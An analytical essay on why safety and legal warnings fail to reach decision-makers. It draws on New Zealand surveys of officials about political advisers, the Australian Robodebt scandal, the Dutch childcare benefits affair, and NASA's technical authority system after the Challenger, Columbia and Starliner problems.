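Early in 2005 the researchers had a questionnaire sent to 546 senior officials in 20 departments and the police, and 188 replied (34.4 per cent). In 2017 they repeated many of the questions in a shorter questionnaire and got 640 replies (a response rate of 10 per cent). The table gives the percentages who agreed and disagreed, leaving out those who did neither.

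| Statement | Agreed, 2005 | Disagreed, 2005 | Agreed, 2017 | Disagreed, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers prevent departmental advice from reaching ministers | 15.4 | 48.9 | 30.9 | 32.2 |
| Advisers hinder officials' access to ministers | 22.4 | 38.6 | 31.9 | 27.4 |
| Advisers do not encourage frank advice on all the options | 35.7 | 39.1 | 42.7 | 20.6 |
| Officials are now less likely to give comprehensive, free and frank advice | not asked | not asked | 53.3 | 25.0 |

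The share of officials who agreed that advisers block advice doubled, but slightly more of them disagreed than agreed in 2017. The share who called relations between advisers and officials generally positive fell from 66.5 to 44.8 per cent.

The 53.3 per cent figure is the share of respondents who believed that advice had become less frank. The researchers had not asked that question in 2005, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. The result also does not single out advisers as the cause. Victoria University of Wellington's *Free and frank advice fast disappearing* (2017) quotes one respondent who blamed ministers' lack of ability and senior officials who shield ministers from experts, so that everything arrives second or third hand. Robodebt later showed that officials can be gatekeepers too.

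### How far to trust the comparison

Both surveys recorded what officials thought advisers did, and nobody checked whether particular papers had gone missing. In the first survey, 49.4 per cent of those who answered said an adviser had at some time impeded their work or their department's. But most of the complaints they described were about advisers who had attached their own comments to a briefing, got something wrong or disagreed. One chief executive wrote that advisers had impeded the department only by persuading the minister to do something else, "which seems entirely legitimate!"

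The samples also differed. The State Services Commission supported the 2005 survey but declined to support another in 2017, so the researchers turned to the Institute of Public Administration New Zealand (IPANZ), a professional body, which sent the questionnaire to the members on its database. The researchers acknowledge that this group is not a representative sample of public servants and that readers should treat the results with some caution. About a fifth of respondents were retired, consultants or otherwise outside the public sector.

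Random error is the least of the problems. If both samples had been random, with about 500 people answering the question on blocked advice in 2017, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.154 × 0.846/188 + 0.309 × 0.691/500) ≈ 0.033

or 3.3 percentage points. The actual difference is 15.5 points, far too large to put down to luck. But the formula assumes random samples, and it cannot correct for a questionnaire that went to a different group of people, nine in ten of whom did not answer. Officials with a grievance against advisers may have been keener to reply.

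The difference in respondents' rank between the two surveys probably doesn't explain the whole rise. In 2005, 87 per cent of respondents came from the top three tiers of management, compared with 47 per cent in 2017. Less experienced officials were more inclined in 2005 to think that advisers blocked advice, so a more junior sample should push the figure up. But Shaw and Eichbaum found that rank made little difference to people's answers in 2017. If senior and junior officials were about equally critical by then, the senior ones must have been more critical than the mostly senior group of 2005.

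Politics could also explain some of the change. The 2005 survey fell midway through a Labour-led government, and the 2017 survey near the end of nine years under the National Party. Two surveys are too few to separate a lasting trend from the habits of one party or of a government that has been in office too long.

### Two later surveys

A survey in September and October 2022, commissioned by IPANZ and BusinessDesk, gave a more mixed picture. Its 771 respondents were again not a representative sample. IPANZ's *Public Sector Journal 46.2* (2023) reports that 31.3 per cent thought officials had become less likely to give frank advice and 32.5 per cent did not. Gill, in *The State of the Core State*, contrasts this even split with the decline between 2005 and 2017.

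Opinion of advisers does not seem to have improved in the same way. In 2022, about 24 per cent of respondents agreed that advisers do not encourage frank advice on all the options, and just over 11 per cent disagreed. Both figures are well below those for 2017, but nearly two-thirds of respondents took no side, perhaps because many had little contact with advisers. Among those who did take a side, about 48 per cent agreed in 2005, 67 per cent in 2017 and 68 per cent in 2022. On the broader question of whether officials had become less frank, agreement calculated the same way fell from 68 per cent in 2017 to 49 per cent in 2022. The samples differ too much for these comparisons to be more than suggestive.

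The 2022 comments also show that an unreceptive government can discourage advice even after it leaves office. One official recalled that in National's third term "most advice was self-censored", because everyone knew what would annoy ministers. After the change of government in 2017, some senior officials struggled to offer new ideas even though ministers seemed to want them. Replacing a minister or an adviser may therefore not be enough to get officials to offer advice freely again.

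Peter Hughes, then Public Service Commissioner, told BusinessDesk that he had no evidence of a huge problem. He said officials still gave frank advice, but much more of it was now oral. The census figure of 71 per cent gives his view some support. The Public Service Commission's *Public Service Census System Report* also shows that only 13 per cent of the staff who prepare ministerial advice disagreed that their organisation was frank. But the question was about the advice an organisation gives, so an official whose department writes excellent warnings could truthfully agree even if an adviser threw half of them away.

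### The case for having a filter

Ministers cannot read everything, so somebody has to choose what reaches them. Shaw and Eichbaum accept that what an official sees as interference, an adviser may see as sensible management of the minister's workload. There is little point in sending a minister a detailed proposal that the government would never adopt. Other researchers have found that ministers value advisers who filter well.

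An adviser who removes advice that does not fit the government's programme will tend to remove evidence that the programme is dangerous, unless someone has made an exception for such evidence. Eichbaum and Shaw argue that under New Zealand's constitutional conventions a minister may reject officials' advice but may not refuse to receive it. If they are right, an adviser may summarise a warning or argue against it, but should not withhold it.

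Advisers can also protect officials' independence. An adviser can bargain with a coalition partner so that officials don't have to. In 2005 more than half the officials surveyed thought advisers made a positive contribution to policy, and several said advisers helped keep departments out of party politics. *Revisiting politicization* (2008), which also drew on a survey of senior New Zealand officials, concluded that the risk to their neutrality was "not as great as is sometimes alleged". *From ménage à trois back to pas de deux* is compatible with that conclusion, since the main risk it identifies is that officials will be shut out, and a department can stay neutral even if the minister hears nothing from it.

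For *Administrative Politicization or Contestability* (2017), Öhberg, Munk Christiansen and Niklasson surveyed 657 managers in the Danish and Swedish civil services. Their findings support the distinction: political recruitment to top posts, such as Sweden's state secretaries, restricted officials' access to the minister but did not substantially politicise the policy process. Danish officials felt more challenged by political advisers than Swedish officials did, even though Denmark has relatively few, so the number of advisers is a poor guide to how much they hinder officials.

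The British evidence is more favourable to advisers, but it comes from the advisers themselves. *New Life at the Top* (LSE GV314 Group, 2012), by a team of staff and students at the London School of Economics, reports a survey of 125 people who had advised Labour ministers between 1997 and 2010. Of these, 68 per cent said their advice agreed with that of senior civil servants more often than not, and only 11 per cent said it tended to disagree. The agreement may be real, but it may also reflect officials' incentives. One interviewee said that getting the adviser to agree was the best way for an official to make sure a policy reached the minister, and officials who follow that rule will raise few disagreements with an adviser.

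Niklasson, Christiansen and Öhberg (2019), in *Speaking truth to power*, asked ministry staff in Denmark and Sweden how they would respond to a lawful policy that they believed would severely harm the country. Political advisers were more likely than civil servants to say they would raise their concerns internally. The survey recorded only what staff said they would do, but the result is plausible because an adviser who shares the minister's aims can criticise a plan without seeming disloyal. An official with a safety warning might therefore do well to persuade the adviser first, provided the official can still reach the minister if that fails.

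Shaw and Eichbaum think that a minister who wants a contest of ideas is unlikely to tolerate an adviser who blocks it, so if blocking has increased, some ministers may be allowing or even encouraging it. This assumes that ministers know what their advisers hold back. A minister who sees only the papers that advisers pass on may go on believing that officials have no objections until one of them raises an objection in person.

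## Robodebt: warnings about an unlawful automated system

Robodebt was an automated scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that its method did not fit the law. It was mostly officials who removed mention of this legal problem from the papers for ministers, whereas New Zealand officials complain that political advisers keep papers from ministers. The Department of Human Services paid benefits and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law.

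### How averaging invents income

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax data that the Department of Human Services used showed only what employers had paid the person over a year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission explains in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that the department divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. It then asked the person to explain any gap. If the person could not show that the average was wrong, the department demanded money back.

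Take someone who earns A$26,000 between July and December, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims benefit from January to June with no earnings. She correctly reports zero for each of her 13 fortnights on benefit. Averaging gives

26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 for every fortnight

and so produces 13 × 1,000 = A$13,000 of income that she seems to have hidden. Suppose, in round invented numbers, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. The department would then claim 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) × 13 = A$5,850 from someone who owed nothing.

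Income averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but few people on benefits have them. The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that less than 3 per cent of people on youth payments and around 5 per cent of those on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, had stable income over a year. Among the rest, more than 90 per cent had periods when their income differed from their average by more than A$100 a fortnight. Better software could not have fixed the problem, because an annual total does not show when the money arrived.

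Human Services had evidence of this before the scheme began. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General’s Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). (Some of the differences may have been small.)

Staff had used averaging before Robodebt, which later made it easier to defend. But they had used it rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the person's income was regular. They could also use legal powers to obtain payslips and bank statements. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find those records themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held years earlier. The department applied the average even to people who had never received its letter.

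### The advice that Cabinet did not see

The idea came from a compliance branch in Human Services that was under pressure to review more cases. In June 2014 its staff, who were not lawyers, wrote that legislation was no barrier. They had misread the section of the Social Security Act they cited, which allows averaging only in specific circumstances. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that Tenille Collins, an assistant director, had reservations about pushing ahead without testing the idea on policy, legal or outside experts. Her director, Jayson Ryman, shared them but felt he had no time. Nobody in the department designing the scheme had yet concluded that it was unlawful.

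Social Services produced that warning within months. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director there, wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation". The department's lawyers then advised that a debt calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Despite the tentative wording, Cameron Brown, a former director at Social Services, told the Royal Commission that the advice was "as definitive as I've ever seen", SBS reported. Social Services did not pass the advice to Human Services. Its staff commonly withheld legal advice from other departments because they feared losing legal privilege. The Royal Commission doubted that this fear was justified, because the privilege belongs to the Commonwealth as a whole.

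On 16 January 2015 an official named Whitecross strongly advised Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, against the proposal, and a few days later the department sent its objections to Human Services. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for the scheme, sent them to two of his staff with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He then redrafted the brief for the minister, Scott Morrison, and removed every reference to averaging and to the need for new legislation.

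After further comments from Social Services, the version that Morrison signed on 20 February included one sentence on the law, which James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt* quotes. Social Services had advised that "legislative change would also be needed to implement this initiative". But a reader could not easily tell that averaging was the reason the law would need to change.

The proposal that went to the Cabinet's spending committee in March left out even that sentence. Officials had removed the mention of averaging and added that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". Withnell had also assured two Social Services officials that the scheme would not use averaging, and the Anti-Corruption Commission later found that this assurance was deliberately deceptive. The committee approved the proposal on 25 March, along with others from a batch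 of 51 in the social services portfolio.

The warning failed mainly as officials passed it to their superiors. They reduced an entire legal opinion to one sentence for the minister, and Cabinet received an assurance that contradicted that opinion.

The Royal Commission and the National Anti-Corruption Commission disagree about Morrison's part. The Royal Commission held that he had read that the scheme needed legislation, should have asked why the proposal no longer mentioned it, and by not asking allowed Cabinet to be misled. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not accept that he should have noticed the omission. Ministers on the committee sat for four to six hours at a time over several weeks, worked from short summaries, and had to trust departments to tell them whether a proposal needed a new law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's account is more persuasive about how much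 a busy minister could notice, but Morrison was the only committee member whose own papers had contained the warning.

### Objections from staff and the tribunal

Human Services tried the process on 2,600 people in mid-2015, and about 60 per cent did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. The trial suggested that the department would use averaging on a very large scale, although officials later defended it as a "last resort". Staff drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary, but a November email recorded that it would not go to her, on Withnell's advice. The Royal Commission could not establish whether Campbell had been told the results orally or whether her staff had been afraid to give them to her.

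Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, began raising concerns in early 2016. She went to her supervisor, an internal help desk, her assistant director and her director. In January 2017 she emailed Campbell directly, alleging that the department was effectively "stealing" from its customers. According to the Northern Daily Leader, Campbell testified that she had not read all of Taylor's documents and had referred them to the relevant area of the department. Taylor got her warning to the top without much help, but it failed when Campbell had to weigh it, because she sent it back to the part of the department it was about instead of to her lawyers.

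People also challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove that a person had been overpaid, and ordered Human Services to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records. A department lawyer reviewed the ruling and found no error of law and no grounds for appeal. The department complied with the ruling in that case but kept using averaged data in other cases.

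Rulings at this level of the tribunal were unpublished, so other claimants could not cite them. An appeal would have made the question public. The department had no system for spotting a ruling that undermined the whole scheme. Its chief counsel, Annette Musolino, had received a summary of Carney's ruling by mid-May. In July she emailed Campbell a summary of a conference paper in which Peter Hanks, a senior barrister, criticised the scheme's legal basis. The Royal Commission found that Campbell showed no interest in Hanks's arguments.

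### What the Ombudsman did not learn

By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many complaints about Robodebt, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, had opened an inquiry. Wilson and two colleagues from Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and said nothing about the 2014 advice. The department then asked Anne Pulford, one of the lawyers behind that advice, for a new opinion. She wrote that averaging could be lawful as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that this was wrong, that Pulford most likely knew it, and that a colleague had put pressure on her.

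When the Ombudsman's office asked for the department's legal advice, Social Services sent only the new opinion. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, partly by leaving out the 2014 document.

The omission came to light because Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman the minute Morrison had signed two years earlier. One of the Ombudsman's officials noticed the sentence about legislative change and asked about it. Social Services asked Pulford to explain why the two opinions "appear different but don't contradict each other" before sending both to the Ombudsman. It falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet its concerns.

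Because of a written record, the Ombudsman had a second chance to find the problem, but his office accepted the explanation. His report in April relied heavily on an assurance from Finn Pratt, the secretary of Social Services, that the scheme was lawful. Pratt had not asked his own department what legal advice it held. For the next two years, both departments cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme.

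Other important exchanges left little or no record. In early 2017 the office that coordinates the government's legal services asked Human Services whether the scheme raised a significant legal issue, and dropped the matter after a conversation with Musolino that nobody recorded. The consulting firm PwC had nearly finished a critical report on the scheme when work on it stopped, and the department paid for the report without receiving it. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had decided to stop the work. The Anti-Corruption Commission, which cleared her of corrupt conduct, asked PwC for any record of an instruction not to finish the report. PwC provided eight documents, none of which contained such an instruction.

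### A draft in a drawer, then a court case

Renée Leon replaced Campbell at Human Services in September 2017, and Campbell moved to Social Services. Leon had played no part in designing the scheme and was willing to ask about it. In March 2018, after another critical tribunal ruling, she wrote to Musolino, "Did we make an error?" Musolino replied that they had not. Leon later asked more than once whether the programme was lawful, and Musolino assured her that it was. Leon was now asking for the warning, but it failed because Musolino, her chief lawyer, did not give it.

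The Royal Commission thought that honest advice in 2018 would have led Leon to ask why Musolino had not given it in 2017. People who have kept quiet about a problem have a reason to stay quiet, because speaking up would reveal that they had not done so earlier.

Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017. Her first request to seek outside legal advice was refused. In July 2018 a more senior official, Allyson Essex, agreed to get it, and the law firm Clayton Utz sent a draft on 14 August. In September Essex agreed that staff should prepare a submission to the minister. Lumley compiled a folder of all the legal advice for Essex and raised the matter again in December, but by then nothing was being done.

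The department paid Clayton Utz's invoice but never had the advice finalised. The Royal Commission thought Essex must have realised how awkward the advice would be for Campbell, by then her department head, and that Essex may have "dithered" until she left the department. Lumley had done nearly everything an official in her position could be asked to do, but the advice still needed a superior to take it further.

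Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. Human Services asked the government's law office for advice on answering Masterton's claim. In a draft dated 27 March, the office advised that she had good prospects of winning and recommended consulting a more senior lawyer, possibly the Solicitor-General. Earlier that month, Leon had told the Ombudsman that the scheme's legal position was "not uncertain", and the Ombudsman had removed a section on legality from a new report. Leon did not correct her statement after reading the draft advice, and the Royal Commission later called the statement misleading.

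The question took five months to reach the Solicitor-General, who advised on 24 September that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. Leon received the opinion the same day, but the minister, Stuart Robert, learned of it only on 29 October, and Social Services only on 7 November. The Royal Commission thought the delay might reflect a culture that discouraged people from passing on bad news, and did not suggest bad faith. On 19 November Robert announced that the government would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income.

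Social Services lawyers had reached much the same conclusion five years earlier. The main difference in 2019 was that a court might soon have ruled on the question, and officials could not avoid a ruling by leaving a document in draft.

### Why people kept quiet

Averaging made it possible to plan 866,857 reviews and savings of about A$1 billion. Morrison had made clear, publicly and in meetings, that he wanted savings from welfare. Officials told the Royal Commission of a need to "just get it done", and one described the fear of delivering bad news.

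Nobody seems to have ordered the officials to break the law. Morrison swore that he never said he wished to proceed without legislation, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission notes that every official who gave evidence to it on the point agreed. That clears him of giving an improper instruction, but it also suggests that some officials needed little instruction, as the yes-men model would predict.

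Government lawyers testified that the culture at Human Services discouraged independence. When an acting secretary asked in January 2017 whether averaging was lawful, the lawyers found only arguments that the Royal Commission described as weak and unconvincing. One of them, Mark Gladman, said he had raised concerns that year, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). The Royal Commission found that Campbell had stopped work on the acting secretary's request. It also inferred that Musolino never recommended independent advice because she knew Campbell and a deputy secretary, Malisa Golightly, did not want it. The Anti-Corruption Commission later cleared Campbell and Musolino of corrupt conduct.

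Ministers also asked few hard questions. Christian Porter, the minister for Social Services in 2017, could have told his department to show him its legal advice but did not. Alan Tudge at Human Services asked officials for a lot of information, some of which they got wrong, and made the system easier to use. But he thought Cabinet's decision bound him, so he did not change averaging itself. Officials told his successor, Michael Keenan, that the legal basis was "sound".

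Ignorance and overwork explain some of this. The compliance staff thought averaging had always been allowed, and the Royal Commission could not conclude that Ryman had meant to mislead Cabinet. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) describes one senior official who received an average of 4,000 emails a month. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement of a class action over the scheme, thought "a stuff-up (even a massive one)" was likelier than a conspiracy, but he wrote that in 2021, before the Royal Commission had examined the emails. The people who withheld the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman had read it, so ignorance cannot explain that decision.

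### Harm and repayment

The Prime Minister of Australia said the scheme had more than 500,000 victims. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme. It knew of a third death that appeared to be connected, and was confident there were others. Recipients said they were made to feel like criminals. Some staff were also badly affected, including one who listened to suicide attempts over the phone and was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

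The scheme also lost money. Budgets from 2014–15 to 2021–22 included A$4.77 billion in expected savings, but the scheme saved an estimated A$406 million. Running it, defending it and winding it up cost about A$971 million, leaving the government A$565 million worse off. In 2020 the government settled the class action, reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, and committed to repaying what it had wrongly collected.

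### Who answered for it

The Royal Commission, under the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and, in a sealed chapter, referred individuals to other bodies. The Australian Public Service Commission then oversaw inquiries into 16 current and former officials, including former department heads. The reviewers found that 12 of them had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times in all. Of these, 42 were failures of care and diligence, ten were failures of honesty and integrity, and seven involved giving false or misleading information.

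The penalties were light. Four people still in the public service received sanctions ranging from reprimands and fines to demotion. The law did not allow sanctions against those who had left, though some might otherwise have been dismissed. For five years, those who had left must disclose the finding if asked when applying for public service work.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission first decided to take no action on the six people referred to it. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a new decision led to an investigation. In March 2026 the commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by misleading Social Services in 2015 and Wilson by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared Morrison, Campbell, Musolino and Catherine Halbert, another Social Services official. Neither Withnell nor Wilson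 will be prosecuted on the commission's referral, because their key admissions in its hearings are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the other evidence was not enough.

These inquiries are much better at punishing officials who lie than those who stay silent, because deceiving an investigator may leave evidence such as an email, while deciding not to ask for legal advice leaves no record. The Anti-Corruption Commission agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms but pointed out that serious maladministration is not the same as corruption.

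### What changed and what did not

Several of the reforms proposed by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) apply directly to places where the warnings failed:

- A budget proposal must state whether it needs a change in the law, and any legal advice on the point must accompany it. Under this rule, Cabinet would have received the 2014 advice.
- Departments must finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not. For the Clayton Utz draft, that deadline would have fallen in November 2018.
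- Officials have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman.

In February 2026 the prime minister's department told the Anti-Corruption Commission that the government had implemented the changes concerning budget proposals and the Ombudsman, and most of those concerning lawyers. Parliament had also changed the law in 2024 to let the Public Service Commissioner investigate former department heads.

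The budget rule is weak when a department never consults a lawyer, because it may then have no advice to attach. Human Services had no legal advice of its own when the scheme went to Cabinet. The Anti-Corruption Commission thought the surest protection would be to require a written opinion from an independent lawyer before Cabinet considers any such measure, though it judged the existing reforms sufficient.

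The government declined to repeal the section of freedom of information law that keeps Cabinet documents secret, and it has not restored secretaries' tenure as Podger proposes. The Royal Commission also wanted the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. When the corruption findings came out in March 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decision-making in government.

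### Does tenure explain it?

The loss of tenure can explain only part of what happened. If Podger is right that only secretaries lost the ordinary protections against dismissal, then Withnell, Wilson, Musolino and Essex, who held the posts where the warnings stopped, still had them. Secretaries on the same kind of contract also behaved differently. Leon asked her chief counsel directly whether the scheme was legal, while the Royal Commission found that Campbell avoided the question.

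Podger would reply that senior staff copy their secretary, and some evidence supports this. The Royal Commission believed that Musolino kept quiet because of what Campbell wanted to hear, and that Essex may have hesitated for a similar reason. But officials with tenure could still hope for promotion, and the code of conduct inquiries found that the service had celebrated and promoted people for "delivering". Restoring secretaries' tenure might have made Campbell's department more receptive to bad news, but it would not have put the 2014 advice in front of Cabinet. The new budget rule would have done that regardless of anyone's employment terms.

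The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows a similar failure outside the Westminster system. The Dutch tax office wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay their childcare benefit, often ruining them. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser in its benefits division, wrote a memo telling the division's managers that the office had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. The managers did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only years later. Neither Australian contracts nor a reluctance to speak can explain this failure, because Palmen gave a clear written legal warning to people who could have acted on it. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and in December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.

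## NASA: engineers with authority outside the project

The Dutch managers could set aside Sandra Palmen's memo and carry on without her agreement, but a project manager at NASA, the American space agency, needs specialists to agree before accepting a safety risk. The agency appoints and funds these specialists separately from the project. NASA set up this arrangement, an independent technical authority, after it lost two space shuttles and fourteen astronauts, both times despite concerns raised by engineers.

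### Challenger and Columbia

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would fail in the cold. NASA's managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers paused the call, overruled their own engineers and then recommended launching. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final launch decision had never heard about the engineers' objections.

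A piece of foam insulation hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during its launch on 16 January 2003. The next morning a manager logged a call from a photo lab engineer reporting a debris hit, according to the accident board's chronology, which Spaceflight Now reproduced. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, but managers declined to request them, and so went without evidence that might have changed their minds. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, and another seven astronauts died.

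### How a known fault comes to look safe

In her 1996 study of the Challenger decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called what she found the "normalisation of deviance". *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a gradual drift in which people come to accept a breach of safety norms because no disaster has followed. Engineers had openly recorded erosion of the O-rings on earlier flights, and each safe return seemed to confirm that the joints could tolerate it. By 1986 the burden of proof had reversed, so people who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe, when others should have had to show that it was safe.

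Safe returns are weaker evidence than they seem. Challenger's last launch was the shuttle programme's 25th. Suppose the chance of losing a shuttle had been as high as 1 in 25 on every flight. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been

(24/25)²⁴ ≈ 0.38

Someone who initially thought a risk of 1 in 25 and a risk of 1 in 1,000 were equally likely should still have given the 1 in 25 figure a 28 per cent chance after those 24 safe flights. A count of safe landings also does not include the eroded O-rings, which were evidence that the joints were not working as designed.

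In Vaughan's explanation, unlike in the yes-men model, people's honest estimate of the risk has itself drifted, so a secure job would not correct it. No one has to act in bad faith or out of fear. But her explanation fits the managers better than it fits the engineers on the teleconference, who saw the danger and said so. The presidential commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its advice to accommodate a major customer, which is much closer to the yes-men model.

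### What the Columbia board wanted

After the Challenger accident, investigators criticised a "silent safety" system that lacked staff, independence and authority. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find something much better but found a "broken safety culture" in which cost and schedule took priority over safety, as Warwick reported for Flight International. NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 per cent in the 1990s.

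The board wanted to take control of technical rules away from the people who had to meet a deadline. As board member Stephen Turcotte put it, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board proposed an independent authority with complete control over the shuttle's specifications and requirements, and over waivers, which are formal permissions to depart from a requirement. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *CAIB recommendations* (2003) called for headquarters to fund this authority directly and for it to have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

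### Who signs, who pays and who can grant a waiver

NASA reorganised its management in 2005, and NASA (2013) traces both its technical authority and its protection of dissenting opinions to the Columbia board. Under the agency's governance handbook (NASA, 2023), the administrator, who heads the agency, delegates authority over engineering and safety through the associate administrator to the chief engineer and the chief of safety and mission assurance. They delegate it to the directors of NASA's field centres, and it then passes to named individuals who oversee particular projects. A separate chain covers health and medicine.

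Before a project can accept a safety risk, the relevant technical authorities must formally agree that the risk is acceptable on its technical merits. If the risk is to human life, the people who will bear it (or their spokesperson) and their supervisors must also agree to it. The project manager must then accept the risk too, and remains responsible for the outcome and cannot shift that responsibility to the technical authorities.

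The funding is less separate than the Columbia board wanted. NASA (2024), a directive that was due to expire in December 2025, allows "independent funding" to come from a mission directorate, one of the divisions that run NASA's projects, provided it reaches the field centre in a way that nobody can use to influence the technical authorities. The project manager also has to agree to the appointment of the project's own engineering authority. This makes some practical sense, since the two have to work together, but it gives the engineer a reason to care what the manager thinks.

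The two chains of command also meet below the administrator, at the associate administrator, who oversees both the mission directorates and the technical authorities. Each centre director has to maintain the technical authority while helping the centre's projects succeed.

NASA also divided the power to grant waivers, which the board wanted to put in one place. The organisation that set a requirement normally decides whether a project may depart from it, which stops a project from excusing itself from a rule written at headquarters. The project must submit its reasons and a risk evaluation, and tell the next level of management, which can overrule the decision. Approved waivers go on the project's record. A project can more easily get a finding that a rule is irrelevant to it, because its own engineering authority can approve that finding for an engineering requirement.

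### How a dissent climbs

NASA employees who disagree with a decision can support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. If they dissent, the two sides jointly write up the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. This account goes to the next level of management, with notice to the level above that. Managers must record their decision and give it to the dissenter, who can appeal one level at a time, as far as the administrator. In an emergency, the two sides can present the case orally and write it up later, and a centre director can ask for a faster route to the administrator.

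This procedure covers four of the five steps a warning must pass through. Notifying a second level of management would have made it harder for Mark Withnell to contain Social Services' objections to Robodebt. But someone still has to form the warning and be willing to put their name to it.

A technical authority's refusal to sign goes up the hierarchy in much the same way. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explain that if the authority and the project manager disagree, the dispute rises through both chains of command until someone resolves it. The project manager can't override the refusal, but more senior people can, which largely answers the accountability objection to giving advisers a veto.

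NASA requires a clear rationale for a formal dissent and does not accept "vague or unyielding opposition", which protects managers from people who will never be satisfied. But this requirement favours people who already have evidence, and it can work against people who are asking for it unless managers accept a request for evidence as a good enough reason to dissent. Columbia's engineers, for example, suspected damage and needed images to find out how bad it was.

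### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule severely tested the system. In June 2024 it carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station for a planned stay of about a week. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) recounts that five thrusters failed on the approach and the capsule could no longer move towards the station. It docked after four of the thrusters recovered.

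Thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's earlier flights, which carried no crew, and tests before the first flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits. NASA's investigators found that the agency had accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem. The administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that investigations of the earlier flights had often stopped short of the cause, or accepted a failure as an "unexplained anomaly". This closely resembles what Vaughan described, and NASA had spent two decades trying to guard against it.

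While the capsule was docked, NASA and Boeing argued about whether the astronauts should come home in it. Some of the 66 people the investigators interviewed felt that NASA was being made to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Barkett and colleagues describe the same reversal in the lead-up to the Challenger disaster. One person compared arguing the opposing case to "pushing a rock uphill", and others recalled yelling in meetings. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) reports the finding that people saw the leaders of Boeing and of NASA's commercial crew programme as dismissive of dissent. Overlapping roles also left it unclear who had authority to decide.

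Even so, NASA chose caution and brought Starliner back empty in September 2024. The astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March. During Starliner's descent another thruster failed, leaving only one that could control movement in the same direction. If that one had also failed with astronauts on board, they would have died.

NASA's system therefore did badly before launch and better afterwards, although it is hard to say how much the formal procedures helped. Neither The Space Review nor SpaceQ reports that anyone filed a formal dissent. After launch, everyone also knew that five thrusters had failed, which made the danger much harder to dismiss than before.

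Schedule pressure was persistent. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. NASA also wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, and acknowledged in February 2026 that it had let this goal influence engineering and operational decisions. The technical authorities were outside the project's chain of command, but they still worked for an agency that badly wanted Boeing to succeed.

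They also had less information than shuttle engineers did. NASA was buying a service from Boeing and had limited its own involvement in the design. Aerospace America reported that this "limited touch" approach left the agency without the knowledge it needed to certify the capsule with confidence. An independent specialist who cannot see the contractor's data can refuse to sign, but will have trouble explaining why.

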